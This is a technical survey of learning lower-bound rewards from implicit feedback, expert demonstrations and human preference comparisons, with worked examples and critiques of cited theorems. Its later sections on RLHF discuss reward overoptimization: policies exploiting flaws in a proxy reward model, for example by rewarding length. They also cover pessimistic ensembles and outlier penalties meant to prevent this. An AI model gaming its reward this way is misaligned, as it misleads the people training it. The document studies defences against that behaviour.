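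With exact probabilities, the decoded reward is still a lower bound, and it is exact at the best action wherever rewards differ between actions. Where they don't differ, it equals the average true reward, although it can exceed the hidden reward of a single episode. If the designer sets c too high, the learner may prefer to end in states where its actions don't matter. Setting c to 0 always avoids this, but the bound is then not exact if the best policy sometimes ends in such a state with a positive reward.

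The main term of the regret is about

T^(3/4) · S^(1/2) · K^(1/4) · H^(1/4) · L^(1/2)

for T episodes of H steps, S states and K actions, where L = 4/κ + 1/σ measures how strongly the decoded reward can react to a prediction error. Halving the average loss per episode now takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with eight for single decisions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the extra exploration needed to reach each final state, and leave open whether a better rate is possible.

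The first test was a simulated task with three steps and five actions. One action usually kept the learner on a good path and earned the reward at the end, while the others usually led to a state where the reward was always 0. The feedback was the reward in 70 percent of episodes and its opposite in the rest, depending on the context. After 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the average reward was about 0.7, compared with 0.729 for the best policy and about 0.02 for random actions. The average decoded reward stayed slightly below the true average, and the difference vanished as the policy approached the best one.

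This test provides little evidence about the new treatment of states with equal rewards, because c was 0. With the constants used, the new decoder gives the same reward as the plain ramp for every possible prediction. A test with a positive c would be more informative.

The second test used about 3,700 restaurant and movie booking dialogues. The assistant chose a clarifying question and then a booking, and a language model wrote the incorrect options. By the end of training, the assistant made the correct booking about 95 percent of the time. The state was the whole dialogue so far, so training a policy to reach each state was impractical. Zhang and colleagues instead chose questions and bookings at random for the first 500 requests, so the theorem doesn't cover this version.

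The customer's reactions in this test also came from a language model. In the printed prompts, the model is told to give positive or negative feedback but isn't shown the conversation, so the reaction apparently depended only on whether the customer was satisfied. This is the easiest kind of feedback to decode, so the result is weak evidence that the method can learn individual users' habits.

### When the assumptions fail

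If most actions succeed, the decoder can assign high reward to the failures and low reward to the successes. Suppose a reader always enjoys articles A, B and C and never enjoys D. A pleased reaction then gives A, B and C an h of 1/3 each, while a displeased reaction gives D an h of 1. The ramp from 0.5 to 0.6 converts these values to a reward of 0 for the three good articles and 1 for the bad one. The learner would show D every time, and more data would reinforce the error.

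The decoder can also mistake strong dislike for pleasure. Maghakian and colleagues point out that users ignore most of what they see, so annoying them can be as hard as pleasing them. Annoyance then helps predict the action just as pleasure does. On data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, their two-level decoder led to 34 percent more dislikes than the existing system (95 percent interval, 14 to 56 percent). A ramp wouldn't have prevented this, because the action predictions may have been perfectly accurate.

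The fix was to add a third reward level, −1, and treat some kinds of feedback as definitely negative. In a related simulation with Facebook news posts, the negative feedback was the "angry" reaction. On the image service, the three-level version showed no clear difference from the existing system in clicks, likes or dislikes. That is a respectable result, since engineers had designed the existing system's reward by hand, but it required the kind of labeled signal that interaction-grounded learning was meant to do without.

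Feedback that mentions the action causes a similar error. A reader who writes "not another article about golf" makes the article easy to identify, so h is close to 1 and the complaint receives a full reward. The question-and-answer experiment runs this risk because the simulated user saw the answer before reacting. Xie and colleagues' 2022 method allows feedback to contain the action, but only if all users express themselves the same way. Maghakian and colleagues consider the problem intractable if feedback can depend arbitrarily on the user and the action. For brain signals, Xie and colleagues suggest first using regression to remove the part that the context and action explain, as is already common in that field.

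Noisy feedback can make the decoded reward too low to be useful. Suppose a click in the four-article example means the reader was pleased only 80 percent of the time. After a click, h for article A is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.488, which is below the start of the ramp. No article receives a reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer A. The decoded reward is still a lower bound, but it is no longer exact at the best action, so a good policy is no longer guaranteed.

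Real signals can be much noisier than this. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) decoded rewards from neural signals, and for some participants the decoder was barely better than chance. The robot could still learn from the decoder's output, but it also received rewards from the environment.

Silence is also ambiguous, since many satisfied users give no feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models an event such as copying the text as the result of two separate hidden causes, whether the user likes the response and whether they react to it. It aims for an unbiased estimate of the user's preference instead of a lower bound, so a policy trained on that estimate could still favor responses it rates too highly.

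## Lower-bound rewards inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes the only evidence about a reward is how an expert behaves. For example, a neurologist may adjust a stimulator skillfully without writing down a score. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward from recordings of such behavior, usually by assuming that the expert's policy is optimal for that reward. A recovered reward can be more useful than a copy of the policy, because it may still apply when the environment changes and the expert's actions no longer work.

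Even unlimited demonstrations are compatible with many different rewards. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, and so does any other constant if all episodes have the same length. The lowest value that any compatible reward gives to a state-action pair can therefore be useless as a lower bound. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a constant reward of −1 is compatible, so the lower bound is −1 everywhere and the learner has no reason to prefer any action. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a similar failure in choosing between two candidate responses. The lowest reward over all the functions that fit the data is zero for both, so the learner can't pick out a good one.

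### A reference for the bound

To say that an estimate lies "below the true reward", one must first specify which of the compatible rewards it should lie below. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, do this with a classical formula. Choose any value function V and any function A that is never negative. Together they determine one reward for each step h:

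r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − E[ V_{h+1}(s′) ] − A_h(s,a) · [a is not an expert action in s]

The last bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The next state s′ follows the true transition rule, and V is zero after the last step.

Under this reward, V_h(s) is the expert's value in state s, and A_h(s,a) is the loss from taking a non-expert action once. Over an episode, the value terms cancel on average except for the first, so the return of any policy π is

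V₁(s₁) − E[ total A for the non-expert actions that π takes ]

The expert is optimal because it incurs no penalty. V only shifts reward between steps, while A sets the penalty for each departure from the expert. If A is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good.

Every compatible reward between −1 and 1 comes from some choice of V and A, but the demonstrations don't show which choice matches the expert's real goals. Zhao and colleagues therefore require that, for each choice, the estimated reward be no higher than the reward that the same V and A give with the true transition rule and the expert's true policy. They call this property monotonicity.

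### The penalty

The Reward Learning with Pessimism algorithm replaces the unknown parts of the formula with recorded frequencies and subtracts a penalty b_h(s,a). If one of the expert's actions is missing from the record, the algorithm subtracts A where it shouldn't, which only lowers the estimate. The penalty therefore only needs to cover errors about where actions lead.

Because the formula subtracts the value of the next state, these errors make the reward too high when the record makes an action's outcome look worse than it is. Suppose the delivery robot can take a corridor or a shortcut, and the expert always takes the corridor. V is 0.9 at the start, 1 on arrival and 0 if the robot is stuck, and A is 0.1 for the shortcut. The true chance of arriving is 0.88 by the corridor and 0.60 by the shortcut. The penalty is the difference between the recorded arrival rate and its 95 percent upper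 bound.

| Route | Recorded arrivals | Reference reward | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 360 of 400 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Shortcut | 1 of 4 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

In the real environment, the unpenalized estimates give the shortcut a return of 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15 and the corridor 0.88, so a learner would take the shortcut. The lower bounds give the shortcut 0.65 and the corridor 0.86, so the learner takes the corridor. Planning with the recorded frequencies would also have avoided the mistake, because the same error would appear twice with opposite signs and cancel. The penalty matters when someone uses the recovered reward in the real environment or with a better model of it.

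The actual penalty is

b_h(s,a) = C · min{ √( L·Var(V_{h+1}) / n ) + H·L/n + (ε/H)(1 + √(L/n)), H }

where n is the number of times the pair appears at step h, H is the number of steps, ε is the target accuracy, and C is a constant. The first two terms have the same form as Li and colleagues' penalty for reward-agnostic exploration. L is again logarithmic for a single choice of V and about S times as large for every V at once, where S is the number of states. The third term covers the distance from any V to the nearest point on the grid of value functions that the proof checks.

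### From monotonicity to a good policy

Zhao and colleagues' Proposition 3.3 turns monotonicity into a guarantee by the same argument that produced the central inequality for lower-bound rewards. It needs a comparison policy that is within ε̄ of the best for the reference reward, and whose values under the estimated and reference rewards differ by at most ε on average at each step. If the estimate is also monotone, and the learned policy is within ε′ of the best for the estimate, then

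regret under the reference reward ≤ ε + ε′ + 2ε̄

The argument needs ε̄ only once. When the expert is the comparison policy, ε̄ is zero and the bound is ε + ε′. If every non-expert action has an A of 0.1 and ε + ε′ is 0.05, the learned policy takes at most one non-expert action every two episodes on average.

Zhao and colleagues say that monotonicity is necessary for this result, since ε bounds the error for only one policy. If the error were at most ε for every policy, the regret would be at most 2ε + ε′ even without monotonicity.

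### Coverage and sample size

The offline record contains K episodes from a behavior policy. For each recorded state, the expert provides either an action they would take or a yes or no on whether they might take the recorded one. The coverage assumption limits an average ratio of occupancies:

(1/HS) · Σ d_h^π(s,a) / d_h^b(s,a) ≤ C*

The sum runs over all steps, states and actions, π is the comparison policy and b is the behavior policy. With high probability, the estimate is monotone for all the chosen pairs of V and A and has an error of at most ε under π, provided that K is at least about

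H⁴SC*L/ε² + H²SC*η/ε

If the expert names actions, η is 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest probability the expert gives to any action they take. If the expert answers yes or no instead, the second term disappears.

When π is the expert's policy and the reference rewards lie between −1 and 1, the main term improves to H³SC*L/ε². If the recorded expert always takes the same action in a given state, C* is at most 1. With 10 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the main term is then a million episodes for one choice of V and A and about ten million for all choices, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

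An online version first explores with Li and colleagues' reward-agnostic method, which makes the error small for every policy. Its theorem requires ε to be at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, where A is now the number of actions. With two actions in the same small problem, this limit is about 10⁻¹⁷.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes the learner pessimistic rather than the reward. Its method alternates between adjusting the reward to separate the expert from the current policy and training a new policy on that reward. Suppose the expert always turns left in a tree of left and right turns. The adjusted reward may put a spurious 1 on some other branch, and after 20 turns there are about a million branches to search. A low reward off the expert's path would not prevent this search, because an ordinary learner has to try a branch to find out that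 its reward is low. Wu and colleagues prevent it by training each policy with an offline algorithm that gives low Q-values to turns missing from the data. They then add the new policy's runs to the data.

### Bounding the set of compatible rewards

The expert's policy may be only nearly optimal for a penalized reward, for example if the expert's action has a larger penalty than another action because it has fewer records. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) avoids this by bounding the set of compatible rewards instead of the size of each reward. It defines a reward as compatible if the expert's policy has the highest return from the starting state. Earlier definitions required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches.

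Whether a reward is compatible still depends on where unrecorded actions lead, so Lazzati and colleagues define an inner and an outer set. The inner set contains the rewards that are compatible under every transition rule that matches the true one on the state-action pairs the behavior policy visits, and the outer set contains those compatible under at least one such rule. They prove that these are the tightest bounds on the compatible set that can be learned from the data.

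The first algorithm, IRLO, estimates the inner and outer sets from recorded transition frequencies, so with limited data its inner set may contain incompatible rewards. The second, PIRLO, considers every transition rule within a margin of those frequencies. It includes a reward in the inner set only if, in every state the expert visits, the lowest plausible value of the expert's action is at least the highest plausible value of any other action. For the outer set, the highest plausible value of the expert's action must be at least the lowest plausible value of each alternative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true compatible set contains PIRLO's inner set and is contained in its outer set, a property called inclusion monotonicity.

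PIRLO can therefore test a proposed reward. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for arriving, and someone proposes adding a bonus for taking the shortcut. The ranges below use 95 percent bounds on the same recorded arrival rates.

| Bonus for shortcut | Return of corridor | Return of shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.01 to 0.75 | Compatible |
| 0.2 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.21 to 0.95 | Undecided |
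| 1 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 1.01 to 1.75 | Incompatible |

Lazzati and colleagues tried the check on highway driving data with an interpretable reward. The check is better at rejecting rewards than at confirming them, since a reward of zero always passes. A reward that passes also isn't necessarily a lower bound, because doubling a compatible reward leaves it compatible. Where some true rewards are available, comparing the estimate with them is a stronger test.

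Inclusion monotonicity can require far more data. The main term in IRLO's data requirement is proportional to H³Z/ε², where H is the number of steps and Z is the number of combinations of step, state and action that the behavior policy can reach. PIRLO adds a term proportional to H⁶/(ρε²), where ρ is the smallest probability with which the behavior policy reaches any combination on the expert's path. With H = 10, Z = 200 and ρ = 0.01, the added term is 500 times as large as the main term.

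To learn much beyond what the expert did, both approaches need recordings that include other actions, at least occasionally. Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the recordings contain only the expert's actions, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This excludes goals for which the expert gives up an immediate reward for a larger one later. If the robot's record contained only corridor trips, the check could not confirm even the plain reward for arriving, because the shortcut might always succeed. Zhao and colleagues' method has a similar limitation, since it gives unrecorded actions the maximum penalty of C·H.

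### The linear-programming alternative

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* that Zhao and colleagues' penalty is nonlinear and makes the set of recovered rewards non-convex. In a convex set, the average of any two members is also a member, which makes it easier to search for a particular reward, such as the one that best separates the expert from a random policy. Kim and colleagues write the conditions for the expert's optimality as linear constraints, so their set is convex and they can add further linear constraints.

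The objection is correct but easy to answer. The penalty's first term depends on the standard deviation of V, which is at most H. Replacing it with H makes the penalty the same for every V, and the recovered rewards then form a convex set. The general guarantee would keep its H⁴ rate, which already allows for a standard deviation as large as H, and only the improvement to H³ would be lost. Even with the original penalty, the average of two recovered rewards is a valid lower bound, because it lies below the reference reward for the averaged V and A.

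Omitting pessimism causes a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues set the reward to zero for every state-action pair missing from the data, although rewards can be as low as −1. Suppose there is one state, and the expert always takes the first of two actions. With a small tolerance and enough data, the linear constraints allow a reward of −1 for that action. The second action has a reward of zero because it was never recorded, so the expert's policy is the worst possible under the inferred reward.

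Their theorem would rule this out, but it is false as stated. It states that the expert is within ε of every policy whose occupancy is at most B times the expert's at each pair. The definition counts this ratio as zero at pairs the expert never visits, so the theorem also covers the policy that always takes the second action, and it fails for that policy. The argument works for policies that stay on pairs the expert visits. In practice, Kim and colleagues choose the reward with the largest difference in return between the expert and a random policy. This would avoid the bad reward in the example, but it requires recordings of the random policy.

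They tested the method on random environments with ten states and two actions, where it generally did better than a maximum-likelihood method. They did not compare it with Zhao and colleagues' algorithm. The theorem provides little support for these tests because ε includes a term, (1 + B)γᴴ, that doesn't shrink with more episodes. At γ = 0.95 and H = 20, this term is at least 0.72, while the true rewards of the two actions differed by only 0.1.

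### Large state spaces and imperfect experts

A yes-or-no test of compatibility can be too strict. If the bonus for the robot's shortcut were 0.3, the shortcut would have a true return of 0.90 and the corridor 0.88, so the expert's choice would fall short by only 0.02. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, measure this shortfall instead of rejecting the reward. They also prove that learning the full compatible set becomes impractical in large state spaces, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Measuring the shortfall of a given reward remains feasible in those spaces if the learner can explore. For fixed records, their algorithm covers only small state spaces, and they leave large ones as an open problem.

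*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines demonstrations from several suboptimal experts instead of assuming an optimal one. The set of compatible rewards shrinks as demonstrators are added. The paper also proposes an offline algorithm with function approximation for high-dimensional environments, and tests its approach on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model.

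## Lower-bound reward models trained on human comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score each one. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT have therefore collected comparisons, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the chatbot on the model's scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The usual way to connect rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

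P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x,a) − r(x,b)]))

An answer whose reward is 1 higher than another's wins 73 percent of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88 percent of the time. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. If an answer won 73 of 100 comparisons with another, its fitted reward is about 1 higher.

Only differences appear in the formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can't show whether the answers are good or bad overall. As with demonstrations, taking the lowest reward that fits the data therefore gives an uninformative bound. A useful one has to apply to an answer's lead over some baseline answer b:

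d_low(x,a) ≤ r(x,a) − r(x,b)

This is enough for choosing a policy, because regret is also a difference in reward, so the baseline's reward cancels. But the learner must subtract the baseline once per episode. If people compare clips of equal length and the model rewards each step separately, the comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every step's reward. That constant can lead the learner to end episodes early, as with the delivery robot.

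### How the baseline changes the penalty

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the reward is a linear function φ(x,a)ᵀθ of known features. They fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood and put a confidence ellipsoid around them, much as PDS does for recorded rewards. The ellipsoid's shape depends on Σ, the average of (φ_a − φ_b)(φ_a − φ_b)ᵀ over the compared pairs, so a feature with the same value for both answers in a pair contributes nothing to that pair's term.

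Write φ̄(π) for the average features of a policy's answers and v for the features of the baseline. The pessimistic estimate of the policy's lead is

Ĵ(π) = (φ̄(π) − v)ᵀθ̂ − f · √( (φ̄(π) − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ̄(π) − v) )

where f is a multiplier that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and λ is a small number that makes the matrix invertible. The penalty takes the worst weights once for the whole policy, so this is a form of pessimism about whole policies.

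Zhu and colleagues show why the baseline matters using a prompt with two answers, A with features (1, 1) and B with features (1, 0). Comparing the answers reveals the weight of the second feature but not that of the first. The table adds numbers to their example, setting λ to 0.01, f to 0.3, and A's estimated lead over B to 0.2.

| Baseline | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Bound for A | Bound for B | Choice |
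|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v = 0) | 3.01 | 3.00 | −2.81 | −3.00 | A |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | B |
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.50 | A |
| Average of A and B | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.25 | A |

Without a baseline, the penalties are about ten times as large and grow without limit as λ shrinks, because they include the uncertainty about the shared feature. The learner still picks A, but the guarantee is too loose to be of much use.

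Subtracting a constant vector from the features can change the policy that results from pessimistic estimates, as the table shows. Zhu and colleagues remark that the subtraction does not change the policy, but this is true only of plain estimates. A pessimistic learner chooses the baseline unless another answer's estimated lead over it is larger than the margin.

### One lucky comparison

Their regret bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

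regret ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) · √( wᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹w ), with w = φ̄(π*) − v

Here n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, B a limit on the size of the weights, and C a constant. The last factor measures coverage. The comparisons only have to cover the difference between the best policy and the baseline.

γ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the allowed reward differences. If one answer is far better than another, nearly everyone picks it, so the choices show which is better but give little information about how much better. If the reward difference can be as large as 5 instead of 1, the same guarantee requires about 870 times as many comparisons. Labelers also often rank several answers at once. Splitting a ranking of four into six pairs still gives a valid estimate, but n in the bound then counts rankings, not pairs.

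Plain maximum likelihood has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four answers, which we can describe by whether they have a confident tone and whether they cite a source. A confident tone lowers the true reward by 1, and citing a source raises it by 0.1. People compare answer A with answer B thousands of times, but B with C only once. C is the better answer, but B has a 27 percent chance of winning that single comparison. The table shows the result when B wins, assuming 10,000 comparisons of A with B. The method's limit on the weights keeps the weight of tone between about −1.5 and 1.4.

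| Answer | Confident | Source | True reward | Plain estimate | Lower bound on lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| C | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

With only one comparison, maximum likelihood sets the weight of tone to its upper limit, so the learner picks A and loses 1.0 compared with D. Its average regret stays above 0.1 however many times A is compared with B. The pessimistic learner picks D, because a single win is also compatible with a weight of −1.5. Nobody compared D with anything, but its lead over C equals A's lead over B, which is well estimated.

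The pessimistic learner succeeds here only because the proof uses C as the baseline. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data, which is B's. Relative to B, answer A has a lower bound of 0.07, while C and D have bounds of about −1.4 and −1.3. The learner then picks A whichever answer wins the single comparison, so it always loses 1.0. Plain maximum likelihood does better, because it makes this mistake only about a quarter of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the comparisons barely cover the difference between D and B. But a pessimistic learner is a poor choice when the baseline is bad and few comparisons connect it to better answers.

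### Comparing whole trajectories

People may also compare two complete recordings of a robot or two long conversations. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to be any function of the whole trajectory τ. Their method keeps every candidate reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum, and returns the policy

π̂ = argmax_π min_r ( J(π; r) − E[ r(τ) ] )

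where the last average is over a reference distribution of trajectories. This distribution plays the part of the baseline. If it is the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons, the learned policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the recorded behavior, provided that the transition rule is known.

A learned policy can compete with a better target policy only if the comparisons cover the target. Zhan and colleagues measure coverage by the largest error a candidate reward could make in estimating the target policy's lead over the reference, relative to its typical error on the compared pairs. If the reward could be any function of the trajectory, coverage depends on how often the target policy's complete trajectories appear in the data. If the target policy's action matches only half the data at each of ten steps, the coverage ratio can be 2 at each step but 2¹⁰,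 or 1,024, for whole trajectories.

Ordinary per-step coverage isn't enough, even if the reward is a sum over steps. Suppose a device uses a high or a low setting in each half of a session, and people compare only high-high sessions with low-low ones. Each setting appears half the time in each half. In one world, a high setting earns 1 in the first half, a low setting earns 1 in the second, and everything else earns 0. In another world, the rewards are reversed. Both kinds of session earn 1 in either world, so no number of comparisons can show whether high-low earns 2 or 0. If people had scored each half separately, two sessions would have been enough to tell. Zhan and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind, in which the regret stays above a constant however large the dataset is.

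They also cover comparisons of single actions, judged by their long-term value. Here the method needs no pessimism and takes the action with the highest estimated value, but the comparisons must include every action in the states that the best policy visits.

Finding the best policy for the worst reward is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest a penalized approximation. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Binary Reward Labeling* that no one yet knows how to implement either this method or the ellipsoid one in practice. They instead give every step of a preferred trajectory the highest possible reward and every step of a rejected one the lowest, then rely on an offline learner such as Conservative Q-Learning for pessimism. On robot tasks, the results were in many cases comparable to training with the true rewards. But the labels are not a lower bound, because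 they overestimate the reward of almost every step in the preferred trajectories.

### Overoptimization and ensembles

Reward overoptimization is the tendency of a policy to get worse as it keeps raising the score from an imperfect reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated it. They used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a policy on the scores of a weaker proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell, but the proxy's scores did not reflect the decline.

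The standard protection is to maximize

E[ r(x,a) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where KL measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Zhu and colleagues see this as a form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near familiar answers. It is a crude one, because the price of a departure is the same whether the reward there is certain or a guess.

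An ensemble of reward models targets the uncertainty more directly. Coste and colleagues, whose work Hahami and colleagues build on, trained three to ten models and tried combining their scores by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two methods are pessimistic, and they reduced overoptimization. PDS combined its ten networks in similar ways.

With comparisons, however, each member's scores have an arbitrary constant, which can spoil the minimum. Suppose three models score two answers and a baseline:

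| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Minimum | Minimum after subtracting baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Answer B | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Model 1 happens to give low scores to everything, so the minimum is always its score. The learner therefore picks A, although the other two models prefer B. Subtracting each model's score for the baseline from its other scores fixes this.

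### An effective reward from a distribution

Hahami and colleagues derive the three ways of combining scores from one formula. They start from a probability distribution p over the reward of an answer, which might be an ensemble's scores, and imagine an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p, so large changes are expensive. The average reward under the adversary's best choice, plus that payment, is the effective reward

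r̃ = −β · log E[ e^(−r/β) ]

As β grows, the adversary can change less and r̃ approaches the mean, whereas r̃ approaches the lowest score as β goes to zero. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose that eight of ten models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1, so that the mean is 0.6.

| β | Effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
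| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.82 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At β = 0.1, the approximation is far below −1, the lowest score that any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default, because small ensembles provide little information about the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 percent.

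They also suggest using the same β as in the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves nothing else to tune. They acknowledge that the two play different roles and needn't be equal, so this choice is more a convenience than a result. A Bayesian argument in the same paper gives the formula with both signs reversed, which raises uncertain rewards instead of lowering them. The pessimism therefore comes from the decision to guard against an adversary.

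The probability that the effective reward is a lower bound also varies between answers. In the normal version, the margin is σ/(2β) standard deviations. At β = 0.1, an answer with σ = 0.5 gets a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, and its true reward falls below the bound 0.6 percent of the time. An answer with σ = 0.1 gets a margin of 0.5 standard deviations, and its true reward falls below the bound 31 percent of the time. These figures assume that p is correct. The paper contains no experiments.

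### Errors that all members share

The spread of an ensemble's predictions measures only the errors on which its members disagree. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.2. The spread is then about 0.2, however large the ensemble is. A bound two spreads below the mean should fail about 2 percent of the time, but with ten models it fails 21 percent of the time. Adding more models would average away the individual part but would not reduce the shared part.

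Length is a typical example. If longer answers won most of the comparisons, every model trained on them may learn to reward length, and all will give a high score to a very long, empty answer. Hahami and colleagues cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which taking the minimum score across the ensemble did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was too small or its members were too similar.

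In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) detect exploitation of the reward model differently, by looking for outliers among the policy's answers. They train the reward model to compress each answer into a representation that keeps only what predicts people's preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers in this representation, far from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. They therefore penalize this distance, and report that the penalty improved the trained models further.

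They prove that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. It resembles the ellipsoid penalty, with the average earlier answer as the baseline, but it measures how unusual an answer is rather than how little the comparisons reveal about its reward. It can therefore catch a strange answer that every member of an ensemble overrates, but it will miss an ordinary-looking answer that they all overrate. It also penalizes answers that are unusual because they are better.

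### Choosing among sampled answers

A reward model can also improve a chatbot's answers without further training of the chatbot. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest estimated reward. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) instead picked the answer with the highest lower bound on its reward.

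Their model accounts for some people judging more reliably than others. It multiplies the difference in rewards between two answers by a factor that depends on the person's age, education, familiarity with chatbots and so on. When one answer's reward is higher by 1, someone with a factor of 2 prefers it 88 percent of the time, and someone with a factor of 0.5 only 62 percent of the time. A person with a negative factor tends to prefer the worse answer. The method estimates these factors together with the reward, and widens the margin to account for the extra uncertainty.

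In simulations with three features, the 95 percent intervals contained the true reward 92 to 94 percent of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95 percent with 600. The model had the right form in these simulations, so they are weak evidence of how well the intervals would work on real answers.

In the test on language models, Liu and colleagues used 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries, and described each answer by 2,048 features. Their bound uses a multiplier of 1.96, which gives 95 percent confidence for only one answer at a time. But the regret theorem relies on an ellipsoid that covers all 2,048 weights at once, which would need a multiplier of about 46.

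The method also doesn't subtract a baseline, and instead assumes that the differences between compared answers vary in every direction of the feature space. A feature that depends mostly on the prompt hardly differs between two answers, so its weight is very uncertain and can dominate the margin, even though the feature barely affects which answer is better.

The chatbot wrote 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. Another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the chosen answers in place of human judges.

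| Candidates | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound raised the score by 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Liu and colleagues also added it to three other selection rules, and the pessimistic choice scored higher in 17 of the 20 comparisons overall. They give no standard errors, and the comparisons use the same prompts and answers, so the evidence for a gain is modest.

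The number of candidates had a more striking effect. Increasing it from 40 to 128 lowered the score by 17 percent, even though the larger set gives the selector more good answers to choose from. This looks like overoptimization, and pessimism didn't reduce it, since the scores in both columns fell by nearly the same amount. One possible reason is an error that the margin doesn't measure, such as the error that arises when the true reward isn't linear in the features.

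### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It relies on the fact that the best policy for the KL-penalized objective satisfies

r(x,a) = β · log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

Any policy therefore implies a set of reward differences, and DPO adjusts the policy until these differences fit the recorded choices. DPO is as easily misled by lucky comparisons as any other maximum-likelihood method. The guarantees for earlier pessimistic variants hold only if developers know, at least approximately, the distribution that produced the answers. Developers often don't know it, for instance when the answers come from another company's model.

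Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove this requirement with an ensemble method called PEPO:

1. Split the comparisons into L separate subsets.
2. Train one policy on each subset with a cautious version of DPO. In the theory, an answer that won three of four comparisons counts as if it had won three of six, so its estimated lead falls from 1.10 to 0.
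3. From each policy's implied reward for an answer, subtract the average implied reward of the recorded answers to the same prompt in the other subsets.
4. Take the lowest of the L results as the reward, which is the same as giving each answer a probability proportional to the lowest adjusted probability that any member gives it.

The third step is again the baseline, which here is the average recorded answer. The separate subsets make the members' sampling errors independent. If each member's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the minimum of L estimates is too high with probability 1/2ᴸ.

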